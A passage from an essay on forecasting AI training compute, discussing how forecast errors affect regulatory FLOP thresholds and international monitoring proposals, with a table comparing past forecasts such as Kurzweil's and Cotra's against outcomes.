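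The regulator also has to hire people to oversee the models. Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is 103 to 306, with a median of 165. An agency staffed for 165 models would have about half the people it needed if there were 306.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far is one way to keep the number of models above it stable. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with hardly any growth through 2028. But this approach assumes that capable models use nearly as much compute as the largest ones. If Anthropic's next large model takes about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as Nesov expects, the threshold would rise to at least 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would then fall below it, including some that had advanced the frontier a few months earlier.

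International agreements could suffer more from such errors than national laws. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors are monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another participant concludes that secret projects would be easier and a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov is less worried. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the new methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, so matching that model would still take 10^26 FLOP.

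The right threshold depends partly on what the law requires of developers above it. If they only have to report incidents and publish a safety plan, including some harmless models adds little burden, and a low threshold seems the safer choice. If they need a license, setting the threshold too low would burden them heavily. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models, which would reduce that burden. McCandlish wants rules that also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, so that less depends on the compute forecast.

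### Which way the errors lean

Putting the errors on a common scale makes it easier to see whether they lean one way:

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast compared with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computing power per dollar | about 300 times too high |
| The 2018 trend, extended to 2020 | Largest training run | nearly 300 times too high |
| Cotra, 2020 | Algorithmic gain over five years | about 65 times too low |
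| Cotra, 2020 | Growth in physical compute over five years | about 3.5 times too low |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Chip performance per dollar and spending | some forecasts too low |
| Dean, 2025 | Stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 | about 10% too low |
| Kumar and Manning, 2025 | Models above 10^25 FLOP | about right so far |

Forecasts made since 2020 mostly underestimated growth. Epoch AI's 2024 projection of power for AI was also too low. Before 2020, people who extended a fast trend overestimated growth. Similarly, Moravec's date for advanced AI was too early, and Cotra's was apparently too late.

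Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate growth, but there are only a few of them, and they aren't independent. Cotra's estimate and the XPT question both relied on progress in image classifiers, and nearly all the forecasts since 2020 cover the same investment boom. A forecaster who responds by raising every growth rate could repeat the mistake of 2018. For example, the computing power of chips sold grew roughly 6× a year during the 2023 surge, and a forecast that extended that rate would have been almost six times too high after two years.

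Leaving out an input is a more consistent source of error. Cotra and Davidson ignored longer training runs, and forecasts based only on pretraining missed what reinforcement learning and longer thinking would add. Such omissions tend to make forecasts of growth too low, because developers keep finding new ways to get more out of their computers. But each new source of growth can also run out, as longer training runs soon will, and a trend measured before then will overestimate later growth.

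Forecasts can also go wrong when cautious adjustments all push in the same direction. Cotra started with a rate of algorithmic progress that was too low and then lowered it further, and Alexander notes that her smaller errors also pushed the date later. Forecasters can't avoid such adjustments, but they can publish the unadjusted figure alongside the adjusted one, so later readers can tell whether the data or the judgment was wrong.
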